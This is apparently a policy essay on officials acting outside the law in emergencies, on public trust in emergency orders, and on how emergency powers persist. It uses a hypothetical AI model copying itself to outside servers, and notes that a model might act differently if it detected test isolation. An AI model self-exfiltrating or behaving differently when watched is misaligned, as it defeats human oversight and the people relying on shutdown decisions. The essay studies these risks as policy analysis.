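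## Acting outside the law and seeking approval afterwards

No American statute clearly lets an official order a domestic AI company to switch off its own model, so an official who sees a model escaping may have to break the law to stop it. Some lawyers think she should do so if waiting looks far worse than the violation. She must then publicly disclose what she did and which law she broke, and accept the consequences after a legislature, court or jury judges her.

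An official who acts outside the law has no emergency power to rely on and doesn't claim one. The legislature can ratify the act, retroactively giving it the authority it lacked. It can also pass an indemnity act, a statute that protects officials from liability for unlawful acts done during an emergency. If it does neither, prosecutors and the people harmed can take the official to court.

### Locke, Jefferson and Dicey

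The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of acting outside the law in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He used the term "prerogative" for a ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's permission, "and sometimes even against it". His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke named no court that could judge a ruler who abused this power. If the ruler would not yield, the people could only "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant rebellion. He thought good rulers were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors would cite their acts as precedent.

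In *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810), the former president wrote that saving the country is a higher duty than obeying its written laws, and that an officer who breaks them must do so "at his own peril" and rely on the country's justice to judge him. He limited this duty to people in high office on great occasions. In minor matters, or when there was time for a legal course, he thought the bad example of breaking the law did more harm than obeying it strictly.

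Jefferson tested this with a hypothetical case in which the president could have bought Florida at a good price in 1805, but Congress had not voted the money and would not meet for three weeks. Jefferson thought the president should probably have waited. But if the president knew that one hostile congressman could delay the vote until spring, by which time the seller would have changed his mind, Jefferson thought he should have bought it. The first answer is sensible, but the second is dangerous because it treats opposition in Congress as a reason to act without Congress.

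Jefferson thought that people should judge an officer by what he knew when he acted. He was defending General James Wilkinson, who had seized suspected conspirators in New Orleans and shipped them east, away from the local courts, because he expected an attack that never came. Historians later established that Wilkinson was in Spain's pay and had been involved in the conspiracy himself. Jefferson's rule is fair to an honest officer, but applying it requires evidence of what the officer knew other than his own later account.

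The English jurist A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), described how Parliament protected officials who had broken the law in an emergency. From 1794 to 1801 it let ministers hold treason suspects without trial, but arresting an innocent person remained illegal. Officials took the risk because they expected an indemnity act, and in 1801 Parliament passed one covering acts since 1793. Dicey called such acts "the legalisation of illegality" and admitted that the prospect of one could "arm the executive with arbitrary powers". He was not too worried, because Parliament might refuse to pass one if officials had grossly abused their powers, and it could limit the protection it gave. The 1801 act covered irregular arrests, but a jailer who had treated a prisoner with reckless cruelty could still go to prison.

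### Gross's model and the reply to it

In a 2003 article, the law professor Oren Gross turned these ideas into advice for officials. He thinks that when courts stretch the law to fit an emergency, it stays stretched afterwards. In his "extra-legal measures" model, the law therefore stays as it is and officials openly break it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish them or approve what they did. Gross wants officials to be unsure what the public will decide when they act. He answers the objection that few officials would take such a risk by saying that the model is meant to discourage them.

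David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), doubts that officials would stay unsure of approval for long. Once governments adopt the model, he argues, officials will rightly expect an indemnity act. The threat of punishment then restrains nobody, and an exception meant for desperate cases becomes a licence to break the law. Gross cites Dicey in support of the model, but Dyzenhaus points out that Dicey only recognised that officials might act illegally and never recommended it. Both Dicey and Dyzenhaus prefer a statute that lets judges check what officials do.

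Gross has since suggested that the power to act outside the law might be part of the constitution. This makes things worse, because an official could then claim to be acting lawfully while observing no legal limits, and would have no illegal act to admit.

### What the official expects to pay

Whether Dyzenhaus is right depends on how likely officials think forgiveness is. Let *r* be the chance of ratification or indemnity as the official sees it, and *P* the penalty if it doesn't come, including prison, damages and a ruined career. Let *D* be the strength of the duty she feels to act, measured on the same scale. She acts only when

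*D* > (1 − *r*)*P*.

If the penalty is 100, the duty she must feel before acting falls quickly as forgiveness becomes more certain:

| Chance of ratification | Duty needed before she acts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 1 |

An official will break the law for almost any reason as *r* approaches 1, or as *P* approaches 0, whatever the legislature does. *D* can include self-interested motives, such as the expectation of becoming popular by looking decisive.

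A high *r* is harmless if it applies only to justified violations. Suppose the legislature approves 90% of justified violations and 20% of unjustified ones. An official with a good case then needs a duty of 10 to act, and one with a bad case needs 80. If the legislature approves 90% of both, both officials need only 10, and the process no longer deters bad cases more than good ones. How well the later inquiry distinguishes justified from unjustified violations therefore matters more than how severe it is.

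The official also has to prefer confessing to hiding. Her expected penalty for confessing is (1 − *r*)*P*, which is 10 if *r* is 90%. If the penalty for a concealed violation is 150 and she has a 5% chance of being caught, her expected penalty for hiding is only 7.5. Gross's model requires disclosure, but the official has a selfish reason to disclose only if other people are fairly likely to find out anyway.

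### Lincoln in 1861

Abraham Lincoln came closer to Gross's model than any other American president. After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, he summoned Congress to meet 80 days later, on July 4. In the meantime, he called up militia and blockaded Southern ports. On May 3, he also enlarged the regular army and navy and called for three-year volunteers, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies.

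In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln said that he had taken these last measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because of public demand and necessity, trusting that Congress would ratify them. He stopped short of admitting that they were illegal, but he told Congress what he had done and why he needed its approval. He did not mention that, without an appropriation, he had entrusted $2 million of Treasury money to three private citizens to buy supplies. He disclosed this in May 1862, after the House had censured his former war secretary over wartime spending.

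Lincoln conceded less about suspending habeas corpus. He asked whether he should let "all the laws but one" go unexecuted to avoid violating that one, but denied that he had violated any. The Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion without specifying who may order it, and Lincoln argued that its drafters could not have meant the country to wait for Congress to assemble. He left Congress to decide whether to legislate on the matter.

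On August 6, 1861, the U.S. Congress approved President Lincoln's orders on the army, navy, militia and volunteers, and made them as valid as if it had authorised them beforehand. The approval was in the third section of a bill to raise soldiers' pay, and that section did not mention habeas corpus. In the *Prize Cases*, the Supreme Court's majority said that this vote would have cured any legal defect in the blockade.

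Congress held a real vote, but it had little choice. The Union had lost the battle of Bull Run, about 25 miles from Washington, on July 21, and refusing approval would have meant disowning the army defending the city. An official who creates a situation that nobody can safely undo makes it more likely that her actions will be ratified.

Congress dealt with the arrests only in March 1863, nearly two years after they began, in *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus*. It let the president suspend habeas corpus for the rest of the rebellion and made his orders a complete defence to any lawsuit or prosecution over an arrest or search. People had two years to sue officials and owed double costs if they lost. But the act also required the government to give federal judges lists of its political prisoners. If a grand jury finished its work without charging a prisoner, the judge had to release him once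 he swore allegiance, and an officer who refused to comply faced at least six months in jail.

Those conditions show what a legislature can get in return for forgiveness. But the defence also covered orders Lincoln had not yet given. From then on, an officer with a presidential order could make an arrest knowing that *r* was practically 1, which is what Dyzenhaus warns about.

### Paying the victim or barring the claim

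Congress had earlier handled forgiveness better. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, a statute allowed the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports. The government ordered captains to stop ships sailing from those ports too. Captain George Little obeyed and captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-owned vessel leaving a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse Little, but the Supreme Court held that an unlawful order was no defence and that Little owed the owners damages. In 1807 Congress paid the damages for him, as it often did for officers who had acted in good faith.

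In this arrangement, a court declares the act unlawful, the victim receives damages, and the legislature decides whether the official or the public pays. Later indemnity acts mostly protected the official by taking away the victim's right to sue.

The best-known indemnity act is Jamaica's. In October 1865 Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law to suppress a rebellion at Morant Bay. His forces killed more than 400 people and flogged hundreds. He also had a political opponent, George William Gordon, moved from Kingston into the area under martial law, where Gordon was court-martialled and hanged. The island's assembly then passed the indemnity act, and Eyre assented to it as governor. When Alexander Phillips, whom Eyre's men had imprisoned and flogged, sued in England, the court held in *Phillips v Eyre* (1870) that the act barred his claim. Dicey contrasted the Jamaican act with the moderate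 British one of 1801. He argued that indemnity preserves the rule of law because a parliament grants it, but this is hard to accept in Jamaica's case because the act needed Eyre's own assent.

### South Africa

The colony of Natal, later part of South Africa, passed an indemnity act after a Zulu rebellion in 1906. *Responsible Government in the Dominions* quotes a 1907 ruling by the Privy Council, the British Empire's final court of appeal, that it was bound by the act and could not consider its "policy or expediency or wisdom". The prospect of indemnity also gave officials a reason to prolong the emergency. Natal's government did not end martial law until the act had received royal assent. Courts would not interfere with the army while fighting continued but could do so afterwards, and the book concludes that the government had this in mind.

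The apartheid governments made indemnity routine. Police killed 69 people at Sharpeville in March 1960, and a 1961 act barred claims over what officials had done in good faith to suppress the unrest. After the Soweto uprising of 1976, in which hundreds died, another act did the same and required claimants to disprove good faith. By the mid-1980s, emergency regulations gave police this protection in advance. *Edwin Cameron and the politics of legal space* describes other statutes, in place by 1968, that shielded the police and security agencies from the law when they repressed political opponents.

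In South Africa, most of the people the police shot could not vote for the parliament that forgave the police. Ratification can express the public's judgment only if that public includes the victims. South Africa is an extreme case, but the same problem would arise if the United States ordered the shutoff of an AI model used mainly by hospitals abroad.

### Immunity and pardons

South African officials had an *r* close to 1. For an American president, *P* is now close to 0 as far as the courts are concerned. Presidents have been immune from damages for official acts since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982). In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for private acts. An unlawful act can still count as official unless it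 is plainly beyond the president's authority, and courts may not examine the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official.

Gross's model relies on fear of later prosecution to slow presidents down. The ruling removes that restraint because the majority wanted presidents to act without such fear. A president can still lose an election or face impeachment, but conviction takes two thirds of the Senate, which has never removed a president.

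The ruling does not protect subordinates, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes. If *q* is the chance of a pardon, the official's threshold for a federal crime falls to (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*P*. The threshold is zero when a pardon is certain, even if Congress is sure to refuse indemnity. A pardon protects the official as an indemnity act would, but with no debate and no conditions. It can't stop a state prosecution or a lawsuit. Since 1988, however, a federal statute has made the government the defendant in most injury claims against its employees, so Captain Little would probably not have to pay damages today.

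A president who is immune from prosecution would still need Congress for some things. Lincoln wanted ratification mainly to give his army a legal basis and a budget, not to avoid prosecution. Immunity also doesn't make an unlawful order binding, so a company could ignore the order or ask a court to block it.

### Shutting down a model that hospitals use

Suppose the head of a federal cybersecurity agency believes that an AI model has started copying itself to outside servers. Forty hospitals use that model to check drug doses. At 2 a.m. she orders an engineer at the cloud company hosting the model to shut it down immediately. No law authorises the order, but the engineer obeys. Before morning a patient dies of a dosing error that the model would probably have caught.

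The official can hope for a pardon, and the government would probably take her place in a lawsuit. The engineer is in a worse position because the patient's family could sue him under state law, which no pardon affects, and after *Little v. Barreme* an unlawful order would be a poor defence. The Defense Production Act protects companies that obey orders made under it, but this order was not made under the Act. If the penalty is 10 for the official and 100 for the engineer, and each sees an even chance of forgiveness, her sense of duty must outweigh an expected penalty of 5 for her to give the order, and his must outweigh 50 for him to carry it out.

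The engineer's decision whether to obey is then the real check on the official. That is useful when the alarm is false, as most alarms would be, but the engineer has little of the official's evidence and no time to find a lawyer. It would be fairer for the government to cover the cost of any claim against an engineer who obeys a signed order in good faith, and to hold the official who signed it accountable. A law authorising short shutdowns in advance would avoid much of this problem.

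Jefferson's test applies to her first. If the developer would stop the model when asked, or a judge could issue an order within the hour, she has a legal course and should take it. If she goes ahead without one, disclosure cannot wait 80 days. A reasonable timetable would be:

| When | Who hears | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shutdown if possible, otherwise at once | The hospitals | Which functions will stop, so that staff can check doses by hand |
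| The same day | A judge or an inspector outside her agency | The signed order, the law she thinks she broke, the evidence she had and a copy of the logs |
| Within three days | Leaders of both parties in Congress | The same record, including secret evidence, and the harm known so far |
| Within a week | The public | Everything except details that would help an attacker |

The same-day record matters most because it preserves what she knew before learning the outcome. If parts of it prove wrong, she should add corrections without altering the original.

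Ratification cannot undo the patient's death, but Congress can still decide whether the model stays off, whether the official keeps her job and who compensates the family. It should vote on these separately, since a single vote would force members who approve of the shutdown to also excuse her failure to warn the hospitals. The family should get compensation even if Congress approves of everything she did, because the patient died from an action taken to protect everyone else.

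The shutdown is reversible as long as someone keeps the weights. If the official had ordered the company to delete every copy, Congress could no longer have decided what to do with the model. An official acting without authority should therefore stop the model, cut its connections and lock up the weights, but leave any decision to destroy them to people with the authority to make it.

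## Public trust and compliance when the threat is invisible or disputed

In the hospital example, the shutdown took effect because one engineer obeyed, and the forty hospitals could not have stopped it. Other emergency orders would need help from thousands or even millions of people, most of whom would see no sign of danger. People can see a river flooding, but if an AI model were copying itself to outside servers, they would know only what the government and the company told them, and the two might disagree.

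### Whose cooperation an order needs

| Who | What the government would ask | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Stop the model, secure the weights, explain its behaviour | Officials can get the computers switched off, but lose the people who understand the model |
| Cloud providers | Switch off rented computers, identify suspicious customers | Officials can find and penalise them, at least at home |
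| Businesses and hospitals that use the model | Switch to manual work or another system | They can't keep the developer's servers running, but they can keep any copy of their own |
| Ordinary users | Do without the service, delete downloaded copies, install security fixes | Officials can't check every computer |
| Other governments | Give the same orders at home | The model keeps running abroad |

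An order to stop a model that runs only on its developer's servers works without public compliance, because users can't keep using the model even if they object. The same is true of closing a hacker's account or cutting a data centre's network links. An order to delete stolen weights does depend on compliance, because somebody has to carry it out on every machine that holds a copy.

A deletion order also works only if almost everyone complies. Suppose 100 firms each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when told to. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An epidemic, by contrast, shrinks if infected people pass the disease to fewer than one other person on average, even if some people ignore the rules. Evidence from epidemics is therefore a better guide to requests such as installing a security fix, where each person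 who complies helps a little, than to deletion orders.

Even a shutdown that nobody can disobey needs some public tolerance if it lasts more than a few days. Angry users can press Congress to end it, and officials who expect a backlash may order the shutdown too late.

### Trust and behaviour during Covid-19

The best evidence on trust and compliance comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) compared 233 regions in 19 European countries over 50 days from February 16, 2020. It measured trust in politicians with a survey from 2016, so the handling of the pandemic could not have affected the answers. Google's phone-location data showed how often people visited shops, workplaces and stations.

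Before the lockdowns, movement changed in nearly the same way in high-trust and low-trust regions. Once they began, it fell significantly more where trust was high. Trips to buy food and medicine, which most lockdowns allowed, showed no such difference. The effect of trust also grew as the rules became stricter, which suggests that trust matters most when a government asks a lot of people.

The study mainly compares regions of the same country, so differences between national health systems can't explain the result. The before-and-after comparison also rules out fixed differences between regions as an explanation. But regions with higher trust may also have had more people who could work from home, which would have made compliance easier. The study is good evidence that trust affects compliance, though not as good as an experiment.

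*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries, found that infection rates were lower where people had more trust in government and in each other, but were unrelated to official scores for pandemic preparedness. If the relationship with trust is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections by 12.9% (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). Doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). These ranges are wide and the evidence is correlational, so the results may partly reflect other differences between countries that the statistical model doesn't account for.

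The Lancet result at least suggests that people care whether their neighbours will comply as well as whether the government is honest. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found a similar correlation between trust and deaths across mostly advanced countries and little sign that authoritarian governments did better.

In the United States, compliance divided along party lines. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used location data from about 15 million phones a day and found that counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less between March and May 2020 than counties that had voted for Clinton. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap after accounting for local policies, population density and case numbers. Both findings are still correlations, and Republican and Democratic counties differ in more than politics.

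Guy Grossman and colleagues (2020) came closer to showing cause and effect by studying how people's movement changed after governors asked them to stay at home. The requests reduced movement about as much as the later legal orders did. Democratic-leaning counties responded more than Republican-leaning ones, and they responded most when the governor was a Republican. One plausible reason is that people took a Republican governor's warning more seriously because asking for restrictions went against the party's usual line.

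Public compliance might be harder to secure in an AI crisis than it was during Covid-19, because the threat might be less visible. By April 2020 people could see full hospitals on television, and many knew someone who was ill. *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID‐19 Vaccine* cites an earlier study in which people imagined a smallpox outbreak, which is closer to an unseen threat. Those who distrusted the government were more likely to oppose quarantine and compulsory vaccination, especially if they expected it to abuse its powers or treat some groups unfairly.

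### Tyler's account of why people obey

The American psychologist Tom Tyler thinks people disobey mainly because they expect unfairness. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he argued that people obey mostly because they regard an authority as legitimate, and that they judge its legitimacy largely by how it treats them. They want a chance to give their side, a neutral decision based on facts, respectful treatment and some sign that the official means well. Tyler calls this procedural justice. People often accept a decision against them if they think the process was fair.

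His evidence was a survey of 1,575 people in Chicago, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and their view of legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than fear of getting caught did. But people reported their own lawbreaking, and the laws were mostly minor ones, such as parking rules. The survey also can't rule out that law-abiding people simply think better of the police.

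Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in 2017 and concluded that the correlation was well established, but that hardly anyone had shown that fairer treatment causes more compliance. Experiments have had mixed results. Drivers in Queensland thought better of the police when officers used a more respectful script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, but a similar experiment in Scotland left drivers less satisfied. In three American cities, David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) trained randomly chosen officers in procedural justice and assigned them to high-crime streets. Crime there fell by 14% compared with streets assigned to untrained officers, but residents did not see the police as significantly more legitimate, so Tyler's mechanism may not explain the drop.

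The psychologists Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives in Miami in April 2000. People who saw his return to his father as a moral issue judged the fairness of the raid mostly by whether they liked the result. If AI becomes a moral issue of this kind, careful procedure in a disputed emergency will mainly persuade people without strong moral views on it.

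An emergency order also denies people a chance to speak before the decision, which was the first thing Tyler's subjects wanted. The government can partly make up for this by explaining the order clearly when it is issued and holding a prompt hearing afterwards. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic offered the company and its customers little explanation or opportunity for a prompt hearing.

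### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought the strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter, and recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on March 24, after meeting a panel of scientists, and Congress voted $135 million for it.

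Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so in August Congress made the government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine. Winter in the southern hemisphere passed without an epidemic, but the campaign went ahead, and vaccination began on October 1. Later that month three elderly people died in Pittsburgh soon after their injections, and several states paused vaccination, although there was no evidence that the vaccine had caused the deaths. Ford had himself vaccinated on television.

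About 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, received the vaccine in under eleven weeks. Then doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. At least 25 vaccinated people with the syndrome died. The government halted the campaign on December 16, and swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. Sencer lost his job a few weeks later.

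The vaccine's risk of one in 100,000 would have been well worth taking in a pandemic like that of 1918, but no pandemic came, so people took the risk for no benefit. Sencer continued to defend the decision, arguing that it is better to do too much than too little when lives are at stake. His argument is a fair defence of making the vaccine, but it gives weaker support for vaccinating everyone.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for President Carter's health secretary, distinguishes between producing the vaccine and using it. Officials had treated these as a single decision, though they could have stockpiled the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone. They never decided in advance what evidence would make them stop. The scientists privately thought a pandemic was unlikely, but nobody pressed them for a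 figure, so Ford was warned without being told the probability.

An AI emergency order could avoid all of these mistakes. Officials can prepare a shutdown, warn hospitals and preserve logs while they wait for confirmation. They can also specify in the order which findings would end it, and they should expect to need that provision because most alarms about rare crises will be false.

Writers often blame the swine flu campaign for later distrust of vaccines, but that link is hard to establish because Americans' trust in government had already been falling since the Vietnam War and Watergate.

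### Y2K and the success that looks like a false alarm

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that this flaw, known as Y2K, could disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. The United States spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

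The flaw was real, and it caused some failures despite the repairs. A laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because its software got their ages wrong. People still dispute how much of the spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. He thought that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

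Swine flu and Y2K would have felt much the same to someone who only followed the news. In both cases, experts warned of a disaster, the government spent heavily, and the disaster never came. The only way to tell the two apart is to compare the results with those of people who did not take the precaution, and even that comparison is contested for Y2K.

After officials shut down an AI model, there would usually be no way to observe what would have happened without the shutdown. If the shutdown worked, the company could say that the model had never been dangerous. Investigators would have to rely on logs, or restart a copy of the model on isolated computers to see whether it tried to escape again. The model might behave differently if it detected the isolation, and the test would be impossible if officials had destroyed the weights.

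### What Americans think about AI

Americans are already worried about AI, which might make a shutdown easier to accept. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

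Support for stopping AI development depends a lot on the question asked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll a week later, far more people wanted to stop it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of both questions.

| What US companies should do | Stop | Slow down | Keep the current pace | Go faster |
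|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 16–18 | 12% | 43% | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 24–27 | 30% | 47% | 14% | 5% |

Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS options had no such condition. The polls also used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, more people would plausibly accept a stop if they knew what would end it.

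The worry is also shallow. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. In a December poll by Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, Transformer, voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Voters give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a slowdown, whereas a shutdown could immediately take away a tool they use at work.

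A shutdown would affect a lot of people. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in June, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day. None of these poll questions asks whether people would accept losing a service they use, for how long or on whose word. Researchers could learn much more about how people would respond to a shutdown by varying those details at random in a survey than by asking another question about the pace of AI.

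The closest precedent is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app with about 170 million American users. Officials called it a security threat but kept much of the evidence secret. In Pew surveys, support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, even though large majorities of both parties in Congress had by then passed a law to force a sale or a ban. The app went offline for less than a day in January 2025, returning after Trump promised not to enforce the law. This suggests that general worry about a technology does not reliably predict how people will react when the government shuts it off.

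If trust matters more than worry, as the European study suggests, an American government would start from a weak position. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. AI companies are also distrusted, with 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll having little or no trust in their leaders. A party gap like the one over distancing is opening too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about that outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 but stayed about level among conservatives, at 44%.

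### Keeping trust when the evidence is secret or technical

A government can't raise public trust during a crisis that lasts days, but it can avoid losing the trust it has. Admitting uncertainty is the way to do this with the strongest evidence, because researchers have tested it in randomised experiments. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five such experiments with a total of 5,780 people. They found that giving a number with a range reduced trust in the number only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that it might be wrong reduced trust more. Officials who think there is a 10% to 40% chance that a model has escaped should therefore give that range.

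Candour may still reduce compliance at first. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed Danes and Americans different descriptions of a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. A government will probably need people to believe its later orders too, which is a reason to be open about its doubts when it issues the first.

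There is reasonable evidence that independent confirmation increases public support, though most of it comes from hypothetical questions. In a survey experiment on military intervention, Joseph Grieco and colleagues (2011) found that endorsement by an international organisation made Americans more willing to support a war, particularly those who lacked confidence in the president and used the endorsement as a second opinion. Evaluators who had seen a model's logs could provide a second opinion in an AI crisis, as long as people knew beforehand who they were and who paid them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, but this doesn't show that people would obey an order because independent evaluators had confirmed the threat.

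The evidence on cross-party briefing supports public endorsements more than private meetings. The response to Republican governors in 2020 suggests that a warning carries more weight from a politician who would normally oppose the measure. In the TikTok case, members of both parties heard classified evidence and voted for the law, yet public support kept falling. This was partly because Trump had changed his mind and many Republican voters followed. Briefing the opposition is still worthwhile because it gives people with a motive to object a chance to do so. But it will persuade the public only if opposition members then say openly that they have seen the evidence and agree.

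The case for publishing a full account afterwards rests on examples, not experiments. After Y2K, a Senate committee led by a Republican and a Democrat published a report defending the repairs, but many people still believed the problem had been a hoax. *The Swine Flu Affair* was more useful because it showed officials what they had got wrong. An account of an AI shutdown may also do little to change opinions of that shutdown, but the people deciding whether to order another will need it.

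## Why emergency powers outlast the emergency

The people deciding whether to order another AI shutdown may still hold the powers they used for the first. A government can keep emergency powers by never ending the declaration or by writing the powers into ordinary law. It can also keep the agencies and databases it built, find a new purpose for the powers, or use them to remove rivals who would have revoked them.

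### Emergencies that nobody ends

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979, and ten days later President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency to freeze Iranian assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. It lapses each November unless the president renews it, and every president has. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), Donald Trump justified the renewal by saying that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages.

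In March, Trump had already renewed a separate Iran emergency, declared in 1995 (Trump, 2026). In May he renewed one declared in 2012 over threats to a peaceful transfer of power in Yemen, even though that transition had collapsed into civil war by 2015 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Yemen*, 2026).

These emergencies mostly restrict dealings with foreigners, so few American voters notice them. Egypt's emergency applied to its own citizens. It began in October 1981, after Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept extending it through a parliament his party controlled. Police could hold people without charge, and special security courts tried civilians, who had no right of appeal. The emergency lapsed at the end of May 2012, more than a year after protesters forced Mubarak out.

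### How France made its emergency powers permanent

France declared a state of emergency within hours of the attacks in Paris on November 13, 2015, which killed 130 people. A 1955 law from the war in Algeria let officials search homes and put people under house arrest without first asking a judge. They carried out more than 4,400 searches and ordered about 750 house arrests. Parliament extended the emergency six times, never for less time than the government requested, and once for six months when the government had requested three. By December 2016, 37 of the 95 people under house arrest had been confined for a year or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *France Emergency Renewal Risks Normalizing Extraordinary Powers* (2016).

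The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, two days after a counterterrorism law known as SILT had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Police now needed a judge's permission to search a home, and officials could confine a suspect to his town but not to his house. The powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 (Sénat, *La prévention d'actes de terrorisme et au renseignement*, 2021). It then removed the expiry date in the first article of *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021). Prime Minister Castex and Interior Minister Darmanin had argued that the threat was still very high.

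CIDOB (2024), a Barcelona research institute, recommends that democracies make permanent changes only after ordinary politics has resumed. France passed SILT too early by that standard, but the 2021 vote came almost four years after the emergency. An elected parliament had debated the powers more than once and added safeguards, so calling this a power grab would be unfair. The ministers' reason is more worrying, because terrorism may never stop being a threat. France's Constitutional Council had recognized this problem in 2018, when it limited any one suspect's confinement to twelve months in total. According to its commentary, such a measure cannot last as long as the threat does, however grave the threat.

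### Databases, new purposes and rivals

After September 11, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The programme moved to a different legal basis in 2006 and ran until Congress ended it in 2015. In 2014, a federal oversight board reported that it could not find any threat for which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state, as it did here, and by corroding politics.

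Once a database exists, officials find other uses for it. Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use data from its Covid-19 app, TraceTogether, only for tracing contacts. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could get the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes.

From 2015 Hungary declared a series of emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, which often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. In February 2022, for example, the government used its pandemic powers to weaken a teachers' strike by ordering schools to keep supervising pupils and teaching many of their lessons.

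Turkey declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and officially ended it two years later. By then the government had jailed more than 40,000 people it accused of plotting the coup, fired more than 140,000 people and closed 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). It had also removed elected mayors, mainly in Kurdish areas, and won a referendum on a new presidential system while many of its opponents were in prison. The new constitution let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan govern by decree, so he no longer needed the emergency.

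### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Turkey and Hungary are extreme cases, and the Israeli study chose its five countries because their democracies had declined, so it can't show how often emergencies lead to democratic decline. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It combined records of declared emergencies with ratings from Sweden's V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to assess how democratic each country is. After adjusting for factors such as economic development and inequality, it found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first edition, published a year earlier, put the figure at 59%, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

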